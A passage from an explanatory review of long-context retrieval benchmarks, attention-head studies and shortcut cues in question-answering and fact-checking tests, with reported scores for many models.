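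The test also needs enough prompts to detect rare errors. If a model never gives the room number in 100 prompts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.2% takes about 1,500 prompts without an error.

However, changing the number also changes the situation. A model that answers 6300 when the room is 6412 may still have used the room number when the two matched, since nothing then favoured one copy over the other. The new test measures whether a decoy can mislead the model, which matters more to most users than which of two identical numbers it copied.

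### Distracting needles in RULER

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses conflicting answers on a larger scale. Its needles follow the template "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and the model must return the number for a given key, here "long-context". In the version with several keys, another sentence gives 54321 as the magic number for "large-model", so a model that looks for any number, or for any sentence about magic numbers, has a good chance of returning the wrong one. In the hardest setting, the whole haystack consists of such sentences.

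Two more versions test whether a model finds everything it should. In one, several needles share a key and the model has to return all their numbers. In the other, the question covers several keys. RULER also includes tasks beyond retrieval, such as tracing a chain of variables (X2 = X1, X3 = X2) back to a value and listing the most common words in a text. It has 13 tasks, with 500 examples per task at each length.

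Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models, and nearly all scored almost perfectly on the passkey test and the plain needle test. The table shows the average accuracy of some of these models over the 13 tasks, in per cent. K means a thousand tokens.

| Model | Claimed length | 4K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | 96.7 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 96.6 | 93.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 96.5 | 94.8 | 66.6 |
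| Qwen2 72B | 128K | 96.9 | 94.1 | 53.7 |
| Yi 34B | 200K | 93.3 | 87.5 | 77.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32K | 93.6 | 75.4 | 13.8 |

The researchers set the pass mark at 85.6%, the score of the small model Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. Every model had a claimed context length of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half of them passed at that length. These models are all several generations old now, so the table is most useful as evidence that the plain needle test made them look much more alike than they were.

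The averages mix retrieval with counting and tracing, so they don't isolate the effect of the decoys. A closer study of Yi 34B found that its accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added distracting needles, and by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens when the haystack consisted entirely of these needles. In that setting, the model often returned a number from close to the right needle, as if it had found the right area but not the exact key. Raising the number of keys in the question from one to eight lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

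Hsieh and colleagues also found a shortcut by reading Yi's answers. The word-counting prompt opened with a solved example, and at 128,000 tokens more than 80% of Yi's output on this task was copied from that example. This didn't happen on short inputs. They didn't need a heatmap to spot the copying, because the copied text was wrong and easy to recognise.

RULER's scoring checks only whether the reply contains the target, so a reply that listed both 12345 and 54321 would pass even if only one was right. To catch models that report decoys, testers should also count the wrong numbers in the reply.

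The researchers also tested a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, the same size as the one in the 6300 example but trained differently. It did much worse than Llama 2 7B at lengths up to 4,000 tokens and degraded significantly at 8,000. These weaknesses barely showed on simple passkey prompts of up to 2,048 tokens.

### Needles that share no words with the question

RULER's retrieval questions still repeat the needle's key exactly, so a model can find a key such as "long-context" by matching the string, without knowing what the sentence means. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this exact match. One of its needles places a character called Yuki next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The needle doesn't mention Dresden, so the model has to connect the opera house with the city to tell that the sentence is relevant.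 A harder question names the region instead of the city, which adds another step.

NoLiMa tested 13 models that claimed to handle at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The short-text scores show that the models knew the facts and could make the connection, but they often failed to do so when the sentence was one among thousands.

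Small open models have remained weak on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000, while Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% and 4.0%. On a question-answering task, the two models still scored 77.0% and 75.4% at 32,000 tokens. The paper's method, which adjusts how a model handles token positions depending on the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5%. Changing how a model handles positions is unlikely to teach it facts such as where an opera house stands, so much of the original failure was probably in finding the relevant sentence.

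*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa by requiring the model to cite the needle that supports its answer, in texts of 10,000 to a million characters. One version adds a second needle that agrees with general knowledge, and another adds one that contradicts it. In a hypothetical example, the text might say that the Semper Opera House is in Lisbon, so a model that answers from the text would give a different reply from one that answers from memory, just as the 6412 prompt separates the room from the passkey. Citations are easier to collect than heatmaps, but a model can cite the right sentence without having depended on it.

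### A needle that requires a remembered fact

A lone needle can still stand out from the surrounding text, whatever words it shares with the question. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) designed a test that exposes this shortcut. The model must name the favourite thing of the person who wrote *The Stranger*, and the needle gives the favourite thing of Albert Camus. To answer, the model has to recall that Camus wrote the book and then find his name in a haystack of essays. The researchers call this the hybrid needle test because it combines a fact from training with one from the text.

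With one needle, though, a model can answer without remembering, by returning the only favourite thing it finds. Fu and colleagues therefore added up to three similar sentences about other people, such as John Gould. The table gives the average scores with replies limited to 64 tokens. Each score is the percentage of the correct answer's tokens that appear in the reply.

| Model | No extra needles | One | Two | Three |
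|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 97.83 | 63.28 | 58.16 | 58.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.71 | 90.28 | 80.93 | 74.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.77 | 89.88 | 77.66 | 74.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.72 | 88.46 | 80.98 | 77.03 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.16 | 99.53 | 99.84 | 98.86 |

Mistral 7B ranks first of the five models in the column without extra needles, but last by a wide margin when one needle is added. On the standard needle test, where the question names its target, adding three extra needles made little difference. Mistral 7B still scored 98.41, Llama 3.1 8B 98.83 and Qwen2.5 7B 99.92.

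Fu and colleagues conclude that models with a single needle were relying on its surface pattern instead of their knowledge of the author. The drop supports this, but it doesn't show that the models were otherwise guessing. A model that picked a needle at random would score about 50 with one extra needle and 25 with three, plus some credit for words the answers had in common, while Mistral stayed at 58. Some errors may also have come from not knowing the answer, since the researchers chose questions on which Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each gave a single consistent answer from memory, but didn't use the Qwen models to choose them.

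The limit on reply length also distorted the scores. When models could write only 32 tokens, Qwen2.5 72B scored 64.01 with a single needle, far below the 86.38 of a smaller model in the same family. The larger model started its replies by saying it couldn't find the information and then gave the right answer, but the limit cut the answer off. With 64 tokens it scored 94.16. A tester who looked only at the total scores would have reported that the larger model was worse at retrieval, when its low score came from how it phrased its replies.

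Models can also rely on what they learned in training instead of the text, which tests with random passkeys can't detect. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues gave models passages that agreed or disagreed with what they had learned in training. The models followed the agreeing passages more often, and for Llama 3.1 8B the gap reached 10 points as the text grew longer.

### The attention heads that copy the needle

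The redesigned tests show that finding a word and finding a meaning are different tasks for a model. Researchers have also looked for this difference inside Transformers. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which run the attention operation in parallel, each with its own Q, K and V numbers. A model with seven or eight billion parameters has about a thousand heads.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for the heads that carry the needle into the answer. As a model wrote its reply, they checked each head at each token. A head earned credit if the input token with its largest attention weight lay in the needle and was identical to the token the model had just generated. Its score is

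retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. The researchers averaged the scores over about 600 trials per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified. Models derived from the same base model had nearly the same retrieval heads, with correlations above 0.8. The correlation between model families was below 0.1.

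There are reasons not to trust attention weights as an explanation (see the first section). Wu and colleagues tested their attention-based explanation by masking heads. When they masked the 50 heads with the highest retrieval scores, roughly 5% of the total, every model they tested scored below 50% on the needle test. Masking random other heads had a much smaller effect. In one example, the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With the retrieval heads masked, the model's answer was fluent but recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

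Masking only some of the retrieval heads produced incomplete answers, such as one that mentioned the sandwich but not the park. When unmasked models made something up, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text. When they returned the wrong passage, the heads were active but attended to the wrong place, as one would expect from a Transformer that returned a room number instead of a passkey.

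Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance outside needle tests. On questions about recent news articles, it lowered a Mistral model's F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by between 9.2% and 23.1%. On reasoning problems, masking made little difference when the model answered directly but hurt its performance when it wrote out its steps, since each step depends on earlier text.

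### Scoring what a head writes as well as where it reads

Wu and colleagues' method credits a head only for literal copying, which suits passkey retrieval. In the NoLiMa example, a head may attend to the opera house and contribute to the answer "Yuki". That contribution may be essential, but the head gets no credit because the attended token and the generated token differ.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, proposed a detector called LOCOS that also measures what the head adds to the answer. When a head attends to position j, it takes the values V at that position, transforms them with a fixed matrix W and adds the result to the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits. The head's contribution to the logit of answer token y is approximately

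φ(j) = U(y) · (a(j) × W v(j))

Here a(j) is the attention weight, v(j) holds the values, and U(y) is the fixed list for token y from the logit formula in the first section. A head can have a large weight and a φ near zero if what it writes is unrelated to the answer. In the paper's illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to the logit for "Yuki", while another gives it a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3. A detector based on attention would wrongly pick the first head.

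LOCOS then adds up φ over the needle and subtracts the sum over the rest of the text, scaled down to the needle's length. The paper gives an invented example with a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens. The needle contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, which scales to 58.3 × 12 / 2,988 = 0.23. The contrast is therefore 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. The subtraction removes heads that favour the answer wherever they attend, for instance because the name is common. A head's final score is its average contrast over all correct answer tokens in all successful trials.

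The older detector's best head averaged 0.97 on the plain needle test but only 0.03 on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues attribute the drop to tokens that no longer match. Part of it may come from how the score is calculated, if they kept Wu and colleagues' division by needle length. A head that perfectly copied a two-token name from a 12-token needle would then score at most 0.17. But 0.03 is far below that limit, so the heads must usually have been attending to something other than the name.

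To test which detector finds the heads that matter, the researchers disabled heads in six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They replaced each chosen head's query with an average one, so that where the head attended no longer depended on the content of the question. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on 800 NoLiMa prompts not used in the selection. Scores are ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer appears in the reply, in order. The intact model scored 0.401.

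| Heads chosen by | 5 heads disabled | 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Older detector, plain needle test | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Older detector, NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Disabling 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero in five of the six models and to about 0.1 in Qwen3-32B.

Some of the improvement comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text, not from measuring what heads write. Gema and colleagues showed this with a control that makes the same comparison using only attention weights. Disabling the control's top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the score to 0.148, about halfway between the older detector's 0.292 and LOCOS's zero. The control did as well as LOCOS on two models and better on Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads reduced the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.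 Measuring what heads write made the method more reliable across models but didn't improve it on every model.

The evidence could also be circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, and removing them should lower it whether or not they retrieve anything. To check this, the researchers disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which raise the same logit but mostly from text outside the needle, and the model's answers hardly changed. Disabling the top-scoring heads also left the model's factual recall and arithmetic near normal, so these heads aren't simply necessary for everything.

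LOCOS heads aren't exclusive to non-literal retrieval, though. Disabling them also lowered scores on the plain needle test in five of the six models, but by less. NoLiMa's needles contain the name that the question asks for, and LOCOS adds up contributions from the whole needle, so it can select a head that copies "Yuki" as well as one that links the opera house to the name. Disabling 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B also cut accuracy on two harder tests, from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue (questions that combine several paragraphs) and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong (stories in which an object changes places). Across all six models and both tests, however, disabling LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in only 6 of the 12 comparisons.

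These results are a reason to report literal and non-literal retrieval separately. The heads found by the older detector account for much of the success on a plain needle test, but Qwen3-8B kept almost three quarters of its NoLiMa score after 50 of them were disabled. A high score on one test is therefore weak evidence about performance on the other. The findings may not carry over to very long texts or to other model designs. The NoLiMa prompts in these experiments had only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and none of the six models was a mixture of experts (a model that uses only part of its network for each token) or a hybrid with state-space layers like Mamba's.

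### Where the models of 2026 stand

The plain needle test stopped separating leading models some time ago. *Context Rot*, a study by Chroma, which makes databases for AI applications, tested 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. It reports near-perfect scores on the needle test but less reliable performance as the input grew. Chroma has a commercial interest in persuading developers to keep prompts short, but its findings agree with those of RULER and NoLiMa.

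Developers now tend to report MRCR v2 with eight needles. The model receives a long conversation containing eight nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and must reproduce the reply to a particular one. The other seven replies are decoys, so a model that can find this kind of reply but can't identify the right one will usually fail.

Scores on this test rose quickly during 2026. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens and noted large differences between models that claim to handle that length. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 100.0% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made these measurements itself at the highest reasoning setting, and its table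 has no figures for Claude or Gemini models on this test. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting difficulties with long texts.

That seems a fair reading for retrieval among decoys. A model that regularly took its answer from the wrong copy couldn't score 96.3% when the copies differ, so ruling out that error doesn't require a heatmap. But the question in MRCR describes the request in much the same words as the conversation does, so literal matching narrows the search to eight candidates. The long-context part of OpenAI's table contains only this test, so it doesn't show how well Astra finds a sentence that shares no words with the question. The low NoLiMa scores above don't establish this either, because they come from much smaller or older models.

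## Question answering models that ignored most of the question

A model can give the right answer while making little use of the question. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) reported this for three models that answered questions about images, tables and paragraphs. They scored the words of each question with integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from an uninformative input to the real one. Then they wrote new test items around the words with surprisingly high or low scores and measured how often the models failed.

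They used an empty question as the uninformative input and left the image, table or paragraph unchanged. A word's score is therefore its share of the question's effect on the output.

### Questions about images

Kazemi and Elqursh published the image model in 2017. It chose each answer from a list of 3,000 common ones and scored 61.1% on the validation questions of VQA 1.0, a collection of 614,163 questions about 204,721 images. The best model at the time scored 66.7%.

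The model correctly answered "very" to the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". In the heatmap, a few words such as "how" and "bricks" got most of the credit. When the researchers replaced low-scoring words to ask how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking, the model still answered "very". Across many questions, the top scores mostly went to generic words such as "what", "there" and "doing", while nouns often scored close to zero.

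To measure this on the whole dataset, Mudrakarta and colleagues counted how often each word had the top score in a question. They then deleted all but the highest-ranked words from every question and ran the model again. With only the word "color" left, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy. Much of that accuracy came from the image alone, since with no question at all the model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy and got about 27% of the answers right. The researchers suspect that the model used generic words to work out the type of answer and then chose among the few answers of that type.

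The heatmaps understate the problem because they leave out the questions the model ignored completely. The researchers excluded every question for which the model gave the same answer after they removed all its words, since integrated gradients has little to explain in those cases. Only the shortening test counts these questions.

Two further tests changed words instead of deleting them. The first replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun that usually scored low, such as "childhood" or "tweet". The model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. The second test put a phrase made of high-scoring generic words in front of the question. The phrase "in not many words" cut accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%, although it adds nothing to the meaning of the question.

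### Questions about tables

Neural Programmer, the second model, answered questions about tables from Wikipedia. It translated each question into a program of four operations on the table's columns, such as a program that finds the lowest score and prints the name in that row. The heatmaps therefore explain the model's choice of operations rather than words. The model's accuracy was 33.5% on WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of 22,033 questions.

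When asked "which nation earned the most gold medals", the model dropped the last row of the table, took the first of the rest and printed the nation. This gave the right answer because the table was already sorted by gold medals and the winner wasn't in the last row. In the heatmap for the operation "first", "gold" scored 0.98 and "most" scored −0.62, so the word that indicates a maximum counted against the operation that produced the answer.

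Dropping the last row also had little to do with the question. Medal tables often end with a row of totals, and when given an empty question, the model tended to drop the last row of tables with columns such as "rank", "gold" and "total". On average, 36.9% of the operations it chose for real questions matched those it chose for the same table with an empty question.

If this explanation is right, the model should fail when the rows come in a different order. Mudrakarta and colleagues tested it on altered tables that Pasupat and Liang had made in 2016, and accuracy fell to 23%. They also note that another model for this dataset gained 7% in accuracy when its developers trained it on altered tables, which suggests that such training could help fix the problem.

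Some operations depended on words with little meaning. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation "next", and without it the model gave a wrong answer. The researchers deleted such words from all the questions the model had answered correctly. They didn't retest the others, so overall accuracy could only fall, and it fell to 28.5%. Adding the phrase "in not a lot of words" after the question reduced accuracy more, to 10.0%. The phrase contains "not", which triggered several operations.

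### Questions about paragraphs

The third model found answers in paragraphs from SQuAD, a collection of 107,700 questions. Jia and Liang had shown in 2017 that such models often fail when someone adds a sentence to the paragraph that resembles an answer but leaves the true answer unchanged. Mudrakarta and colleagues used heatmaps to explain why some of these added sentences made the model fail and others didn't.

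One question asked where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product, and the word "Australia" scored high. A sentence about Adelaide's rank in Australia misled the model, but one about its rank in New Zealand didn't. Another question asked who lost his place to Kubiak after Super Bowl XXIV, and the word "Super" scored low. A sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" changed the model's answer.

The researchers then checked the pattern on 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly before the sentences were added. The added sentences misled it on 508. Sentences that lacked a noun or adjective that had scored high in the question misled the model 37% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. This difference still leaves many cases unexplained.

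The paper gives no overall accuracy for this model on sentences rewritten with the help of heatmaps. It prints five failed sentences that succeeded after a rewrite. The researchers also moved three of them to the start of the paragraph, so the restored word may not account for the whole effect.

### From heatmap to measured drop

The heatmaps for the image and table models showed that generic words had too much influence, so the researchers hypothesized that irrelevant phrases containing those words would change the answers. They added such phrases to the test questions and measured the drop in accuracy. They also tried phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "tell me", to see how much any extra words would lower accuracy. In the results below, a combined score counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly with every phrase in the group.

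| Model | Change to the test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Three phrases with high-scoring words, combined | 61.1% | 19.0% |
| Images | Three phrases with low-scoring words, combined | 61.1% | 46.9% |
| Tables | Four phrases with trigger words, combined | 33.5% | 3.3% |
| Tables | Two phrases with low-scoring words, combined | 33.5% | 27.1% |
| Tables | Stop words deleted | 33.5% | 28.5% |
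| Tables | Rows reordered | 33.5% | 23% |

Without the harmless phrases, we couldn't tell whether the heatmaps had helped, because a fragile model might fail after any addition. The image model's score fell 14.2 points with the harmless phrases and 42.1 with the others, so roughly a third of the larger drop could have come from adding words of any kind. The comparison is less even for the table model, since four phrases give it more chances to fail than two.

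The combined scores are also worst cases. No single phrase lowered the image model's accuracy below 31.7%, so users who happened to begin their questions with one of these phrases would see an accuracy of at least 31.7%, not 19%.

We can't infer from these results how often current language models ignore questions. The three models were small, and each had learned only one task. The image model had only 3,000 possible answers, so it could object to a nonsensical question about speaking bricks only if one of them happened to fit. A general-purpose chatbot can object to such a question, and it would normally treat "in not many words" as a request for a short reply. In the first section's GPT-3.5 prompt, "in 1 word" scored higher than the label on the box, which suggests that instructions can still have too much influence, but this is only one example. The 2018 procedure, including the harmless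 phrases, can still be used to test current models.

### Shortcuts found without heatmaps

Much of the recent work on shortcuts in tests looks for them without heatmaps. Researchers hide part of the input, or train a simple predictor on superficial features, and check how many answers are still correct. If a predictor that never sees the question does well, the test contains unintended clues to the answers.

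TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, is a recent example. Its current version pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, ignored the questions and computed six features of each answer, including its length, number of negations and use of hedges such as "probably". A logistic regression, which adds up the features with learned weights, then classified unseen answers as true or false. It was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

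Most of the signal came from negation. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly natural, because the right answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens. It is still a problem for the test, because a model would score points by preferring negative answers.

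The researchers audited 13 other datasets in the same way. The worst was HaluEval QA, which tests whether a model can tell accurate answers from invented ones. The invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones average 2.3, so the six features separate them with an AUROC of 0.973. HaluBench, a later test, has the same flaw because 10,000 of its 14,900 examples come from HaluEval QA.

To repair TruthfulQA, they repeatedly removed the pair that contributed most to the pattern and refitted the predictor, then restored pairs that didn't bring the pattern back. The predictor's accuracy fell to 52.2% on the resulting 476 pairs. They also had a language model write new pairs with the pattern reversed, so that the false answers contained the negations and hedges. They checked which answers were true and kept 131 of these pairs. They then used the reversed pairs to test nine classifiers,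 each trained on a language model's internal representations of TruthfulQA answers. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7%, far worse than guessing, but 45.0% when trained on the cleaned pairs instead. Five of the nine classifiers improved by a statistically significant margin.

This is good evidence that training on TruthfulQA teaches the shortcut. It is weaker evidence about models that are only tested on it, because they haven't necessarily learned that its negative answers tend to be right. When the researchers compared 14 open models on the full and cleaned versions, the rankings had a correlation of 0.915, within the range they found for random subsets of the same size. If some of these models had relied on negation much more than others, the rankings should have differed more. But the 14 models were small or old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

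Other researchers hide the question from a full language model instead of a simple predictor. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer popular multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. It recommends removing the options, letting the model write its own answer and having another model compare that with the correct one. Namjoo and colleagues cite its result that a model with four billion parameters, trained only on the answer options, reached 83% on TruthfulQA. Some of that score may reflect factual knowledge, because a model trained on the relevant facts can reject a false statement without seeing the question. The six surface features avoid this ambiguity because a feature like word count doesn't show whether a statement is true.

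The usual check for tests about images is to run a model with the image hidden. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) argues that this misses patterns a model could learn from the test itself. Its method trains a predictor on the text of most of the questions, tests it on the rest, and scores each question by how much its text reveals the answer. In 2018, the image model's score on empty questions had shown the opposite weakness, that some questions could be answered from the image alone.

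### When "not enough information" has a telltale form

A fact-checking model must decide whether the evidence it receives supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient to do either. To create examples of insufficient evidence, test designers may insert a placeholder instead of evidence, take a passage on an unrelated subject, or look for a passage on the right subject that doesn't settle the claim. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) examines whether a model trained on one kind of example can recognise another.

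They used SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, and changed only the evidence for the "not enough information" items. The first column below is the F1 score on placeholder items, which combines how many of the model's "not enough information" verdicts are right with how many such items it finds. The second is the share of 54 harder items that the model recognised. The evidence in these items was related to the claim, but two people had checked that it was insufficient.

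| Model | "Not enough information" examples in training | F1 on placeholders | Harder items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Placeholders | 1.000 | 0% |
| DeBERTa | Unrelated passages | 0.995 | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa | Related passages found by keyword search | 0.725 | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (no extra training) | 0.847 | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Placeholders | 1.000 | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All five kinds in the study | 0.955 | 85.6% |

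A developer who tested only on placeholders would have chosen the models that failed on related evidence. On automatically selected related passages, the placeholder-trained DeBERTa never gave the verdict "not enough information" in any of five training runs, and two other models of the same type failed in the same way. On the 54 harder items, DeBERTa gave the correct verdict an average probability of only 0.013.

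Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, did well until the researchers trained it on placeholders. Its initial 96.3% somewhat overstates its ability, because it gave the verdict "not enough information" for 45.3% of all items when that verdict was correct for only 34.5%. After training on all five kinds, it gave the verdict about as often as it should. With only 54 items and one general model, the study can establish large differences like these but not small ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend that every test report separate scores for each way of constructing insufficient evidence, along with how often a model wrongly accepts a claim.

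### Whether a cue exists and whether a model uses it

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that when a predictor trained on answers alone succeeds, this shows that the dataset contains a cue but doesn't show that models use it. That paper studies models that look for the error in a record of another system's work. Its test moves one cue and leaves the error in place, so any change in the verdict must come from the cue. The passkey prompt with a conflicting room number works on the same principle. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) also discusses changing the input to test whether a model that receives all of it ignores a part.

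Tests that hide part of the input can also miss a cue. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrated this with pairs of sentences and code words. Suppose the first sentence contains A, B or C and the second contains 1, 2 or 3. The label is "follows" for A1, B2 and C3, "contradicts" for A2, B3 and C1, and "neither" for A3, B1 and C2. Either code word alone leaves all three labels equally likely, so a model that sees only one sentence can't beat chance. A model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either. A faithful heatmap should highlight the two code words, and an investigator would see that they have nothing to do with the sentences' meaning.

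Heatmaps can also reveal cues that nobody thought to list. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that predicted what type of answer a question called for, and found that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. A predictor with six fixed features would never have found that. But an answer's length isn't a property of any single word, so a heatmap of a HaluEval item could spread the attribution over many words without revealing that length was the cue, whereas the simple predictor found it immediately.

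The choice also depends on when the tester needs the result. Namjoo and colleagues' audit requires only the test items, so a tester can run it before testing any model. Integrated gradients requires the weights of a particular model, and its results apply to that model. A sensible order is to audit the dataset first, then use heatmaps on models that score well, and finally change the suspected cue to see whether the answers change. Mudrakarta and colleagues combined two of these steps by running the models under study on empty questions. Because they used those models instead of training a new predictor, the result showed both how the models behaved without a question and what the dataset let a model get right without one.

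### Attribution tracked during training

Heatmaps might also show a model adopting a shortcut while it is still learning. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, trained two small classifiers, DistilBERT and MiniLM, to judge film reviews and to decide whether a sentence answers a question. To plant a shortcut, he added a token that gave away the label to 80% of the training examples, but to none of the validation examples. After each of five passes through the training data (epochs), he computed gradient times input and measured the planted token's share of the total:

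share = |R(planted token)| / Σₜ |R(t)|

The average share peaked around the third epoch, while validation accuracy remained high. The best accuracy scores were 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than in runs without the planted token, but a developer with no clean run for comparison wouldn't have known that.

The measurement works only if the investigator already knows which token to watch. For unknown shortcuts, Dhayalkar proposes tracking how much the token ranking changes between epochs, and calls the point where it settles the "reasoning stabilization point". This point came at epoch 3 in every run, so it didn't distinguish runs with the shortcut from runs without it.

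The runs may also agree because of how the stabilization point is defined. Five epochs give four changes, D₂ to D₅, and the stabilization point is the first epoch t at which the average of Dₜ and Dₜ₊₁ is no higher than the median of all four. If the changes shrink with each epoch, the median is (D₃ + D₄)/2, which is also the average at epoch 3, so any such run would stabilize at epoch 3 whatever the model had learned.

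Tracking the top-scoring words across a whole dataset, as Mudrakarta and colleagues did for finished models, would be a more promising way to look for unknown shortcuts during training. But it would need a better attribution method than gradient times input, which barely beat a random ranking in the masking test on LLaMA 2.

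## Document questions: wrong evidence behind right answers, and evidence found but not used

A model can answer a question about a document correctly using the wrong evidence, as the model in the passkey test may have done when it completed 6300 from a room number. It can also find the right passage and still answer wrongly. An accuracy score counts the first case as a success and doesn't distinguish the second from a failure to find the passage. Researchers have tried to separate these cases by asking models for citations, measuring attention, training classifiers on internal states and removing passages. These methods don't all measure the same thing, because a model may cite one passage while its answer depends on another.

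### Scoring an answer together with its citation

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents in English and Chinese, averaging 40.6 pages each. Along with its answer, a model must give the page number and coordinates of a box around each paragraph, table or figure it cites.

Language models collected the evidence and wrote the questions. The researchers then masked one piece of evidence at a time and had a strong model answer the question. If it failed, they labelled the masked piece crucial. They dropped questions that had no crucial piece or that Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, could answer without the document. The masking step is leave-one-out, used to build a test instead of a heatmap. A question drops out if the collected evidence contains the answer twice, because the model can still use one copy when the other is masked. But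 the strong model apparently saw only the collected evidence, so another copy elsewhere in the document could go unnoticed.

Each answer then passes or fails on a joint score, which the paper calls strict attributed accuracy:

pass = answer grade ≥ 4 and (relevance grade ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6)

A judge model grades the answer from 0 to 5 and also grades how well the cited regions support it (relevance). Recall is the share of crucial pieces of evidence that the model's boxes match. Two boxes match if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. The relevance grade gives a model credit for citing a different passage that also supports the answer.

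The table shows results for some of the 20 models. The answer grades are averages, scaled so that 5 becomes 100. The last column is the share of pages with crucial evidence that the model cited.

| Model | Average answer grade | Joint score | Right pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 | 90.3 |
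| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 7.5 | 31.1 |

GPT-5.4 has the best answers in the table, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is well ahead on the joint score. Qwen3.6-Plus answers about as well as either but rarely cites acceptable evidence.

Subtracting one score from the other doesn't give the share of right answers with wrong evidence, because one is an average grade and the other is a percentage of questions. A model that earned 4 out of 5 on every question would average 80 and could still have a joint score of 100. If the grades are whole numbers, though, we can calculate a minimum for that share. An answer that misses the threshold gets at most 3 and any other gets at most 5, so if a share p of the answers misses it, the average can't exceed 5 − 2p. Qwen3.6-Plus averaged 4.295, so p is at most 35% and at least 65% of its answers were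 acceptable. Only 17.5% passed the joint test, so at least 47% of all questions had an acceptable answer and unacceptable evidence. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 9% for GPT-5.4, while for Gemini 3.1 Pro zero is still possible.

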